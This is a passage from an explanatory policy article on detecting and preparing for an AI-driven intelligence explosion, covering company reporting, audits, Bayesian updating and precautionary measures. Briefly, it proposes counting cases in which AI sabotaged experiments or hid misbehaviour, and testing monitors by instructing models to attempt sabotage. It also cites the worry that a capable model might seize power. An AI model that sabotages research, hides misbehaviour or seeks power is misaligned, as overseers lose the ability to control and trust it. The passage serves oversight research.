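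Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore propose measures based on a company's actual research as well. Staff could recheck code and analyses that AI produced and compare defect rates by how carefully people checked the work at the time. They could count cases in which AI sabotaged an experiment or hid misbehaviour. They could also instruct a model to attempt sabotage and see how often the company's monitoring catches it. That would test the monitoring but wouldn't show whether a model would try sabotage on its own.

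These measures are more useful together. A rise in defects might only mean that AI is doing harder work, but the company would have much more reason to worry if AI were also taking part in more of the decisions about which models to train and release. The company should also compare how much AI speeds up its capabilities and safety teams, because a much larger speedup in capabilities work would leave less time to solve safety problems.

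### Who has the data?

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to report three kinds of information, to officials and to independent auditors.

| Purpose | What companies would report | What outsiders can check now |
|---|---|---|
| Judging how likely an explosion is | How much chips, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes hold back research; the returns to research; how spending divides between people, experiments and running AI researchers | Rough estimates of staff numbers and compute use |
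| Detecting its start | AI's share of research contributions; the pace of progress, including gains in algorithmic efficiency | Released models' benchmark scores; figures that companies choose to publish |
| Detecting a loss of oversight | How the company decides to use AI more widely in its research; AI's part in high-stakes decisions and who oversees it; incidents | Incidents and test results that companies choose to publish |

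AI companies hold almost all of this evidence. As Anthropic acknowledges, public benchmarks show a lot about what models can do but can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Several companies have published figures voluntarily, but Chan and colleagues find the coverage incomplete and uneven. They also find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI's use in companies' own research or don't specify what to measure.

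Outside investigators can help only as far as the company allows. Lorica notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers also have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see.

One remedy would be to place auditors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report commercially sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. These totals would protect each company's secrets, but they could hide an acceleration at a single company.

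### How far should one observation move anyone?

Bayes' rule gives a way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, because there is one chance of the event for every nine chances against it. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if an explosion is coming ÷ chance of it if not)

Suppose two auditors in a row find that a company's research has sped up although its chips and staff have barely grown. Someone judges that this finding would have a 40% chance of occurring if a fast explosion were coming and a 10% chance otherwise, so it multiplies their odds of a fast explosion by four. If they had put the probability at 10%, their odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31%. A sceptic who started at 1% and made the same judgment would rise to about 4%.

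| Starting probability | After one such observation | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 88% | 97% |
| 1% | 4% | 14% | 39% | 72% |

Both people responded correctly to the first observation, although they still disagree. With enough evidence, their estimates would end up fairly close together. But the later columns apply only if each observation adds new information. Two reports about the same models at the same company partly repeat each other, so multiplying by four twice would overstate the evidence.

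People also disagree about how much an observation should count. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But someone who always expected AI to speed up the engineering and then level off would also have predicted a doubling. For that person, the observation is about equally likely whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming, so it hardly changes the probability they assign to one.

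Stating predictions in advance helps expose such differences. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* states that a fourfold gain would make its author expect powerful AI much sooner. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity boost of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the one it observed. Redwood Research's author guessed that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough. These figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is large enough to test. Investigators could find out which estimate was closer by measuring both the boost to researchers and the pace of progress at the same company.

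The lack of an explosion so far is only weak evidence against one. Suppose that, if an explosion is possible, it had only a 2% chance of happening by now, because machines could do so little AI research until recently. By Bayes' rule, its absence then lowers a 10% probability that an explosion is possible to about 9.8%. The evidence would be stronger if AI took over all AI research and five years passed without an explosion. If people who thought an explosion was possible had given it an 80% chance of happening in that time, the same 10% would fall to about 2%.

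### Why the answer may come late

Growth that will explode can look very much like growth that won't. Suppose two companies each double their software's efficiency in the first six months. At one, efficiency keeps doubling every six months. At the other, *r* is 1.2, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last.

| Time | Steady doubling | Accelerating, with *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 times | 4.4 times |
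| 2 years | 16 times | 31 times |
| 3 years | 64 times | about 590 times |

After a year the two curves differ by about 10%, far too little to detect when the twofold speed-up METR estimates could easily be 1.3-fold or threefold. By the time the difference is obvious, the accelerating company has software hundreds of times as efficient as when it started. Either curve could also turn out to be the start of an S-curve, which rises quickly and then flattens. Ord notes that this often happens with exponential growth.

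The generation time, which is how long a new model takes to start improving its successor, might give an earlier clue. In the most extreme kind of growth that Ord describes, it has to keep shrinking rapidly. If companies reported it, a fall from three months to one would be a warning, even if benchmark scores still looked ordinary. If it stopped falling, that would be evidence against the most extreme growth, though not against a very fast exponential.

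Even a good warning takes time to recognise. Sixteen weeks passed before METR reported that Anthropic's models of 15 July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If progress were ten times as fast, the same delay would allow about three years of progress at today's pace before anyone agreed that the warning had been real.

Tests for dangerous goals have a similar problem. Safe behaviour in a weaker model may not carry over to a more capable one, and, as Carlsmith argued, developers can't safely test the stronger model by giving it a real opportunity to seize power. Decisive evidence of dangerous goals might therefore not arrive until a model causes a catastrophe.

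Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, but they still want better indicators. For example, direct evidence about bottlenecks could distinguish the two companies in the first year, when their growth curves can't.

### Acting before the question is settled

People don't need to know whether an explosion is coming to decide whether to prepare for one. In the simplest case, a measure is worth taking if:

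probability of an explosion × harm the measure would prevent > cost of the measure

Suppose a reporting law would do 1 unit of harm, however people measure it, and would prevent 50 units if an explosion came. The law is worth passing if the probability of an explosion is above 2%. A strict limit on AI development that did 10 units of harm and prevented the same 50 would need a probability above 20%. In the Bayesian example, the observation raised one person's estimate from 10% to 31% and the sceptic's from 1% to 4%. The first person would now support the strict limit, and the sceptic would now support the reporting law. They would still disagree about how likely an explosion is, but both would want companies to report.

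The main argument for acting early is that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, as Chan and colleagues point out. Auditors need training, governments need ways to verify an international agreement, and hospitals need defences against new diseases. Nobody could do all this in the few months an explosion might allow. CSET also calls for preparation now, although the experts at its workshop disagreed about whether progress would accelerate at all.

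Acting early can also do harm, though. AI might help find cures, and a delay would hurt the people who needed them. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse its new powers, for example by slowing research at every company except one it favours. Chan, Padarath and colleagues add that decision-makers in a hurry may adopt restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. A rule written before anyone understands the bottlenecks might also limit the wrong thing, such as the number of AI researchers when the real bottleneck is the supply of chips. And if an explosion isn't possible, early action would do this harm without preventing one.

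These objections apply much more to limits on development than to collecting data. Reporting does carry risks, since leaked research secrets could help competitors move faster. But keeping the reports confidential would reduce that risk, and the information would be useful to both sides. Data showing that research was levelling off, for example, would give sceptics a strong argument against stricter measures.

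Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. For example, a government could set a rule that if two audits in a row find an unexplained acceleration, a company must stop giving AI more control over its research until inspectors have checked its oversight. The trigger would have to allow for measurement error, since METR's estimate for Anthropic was too uncertain to show whether the company had crossed its own threshold.
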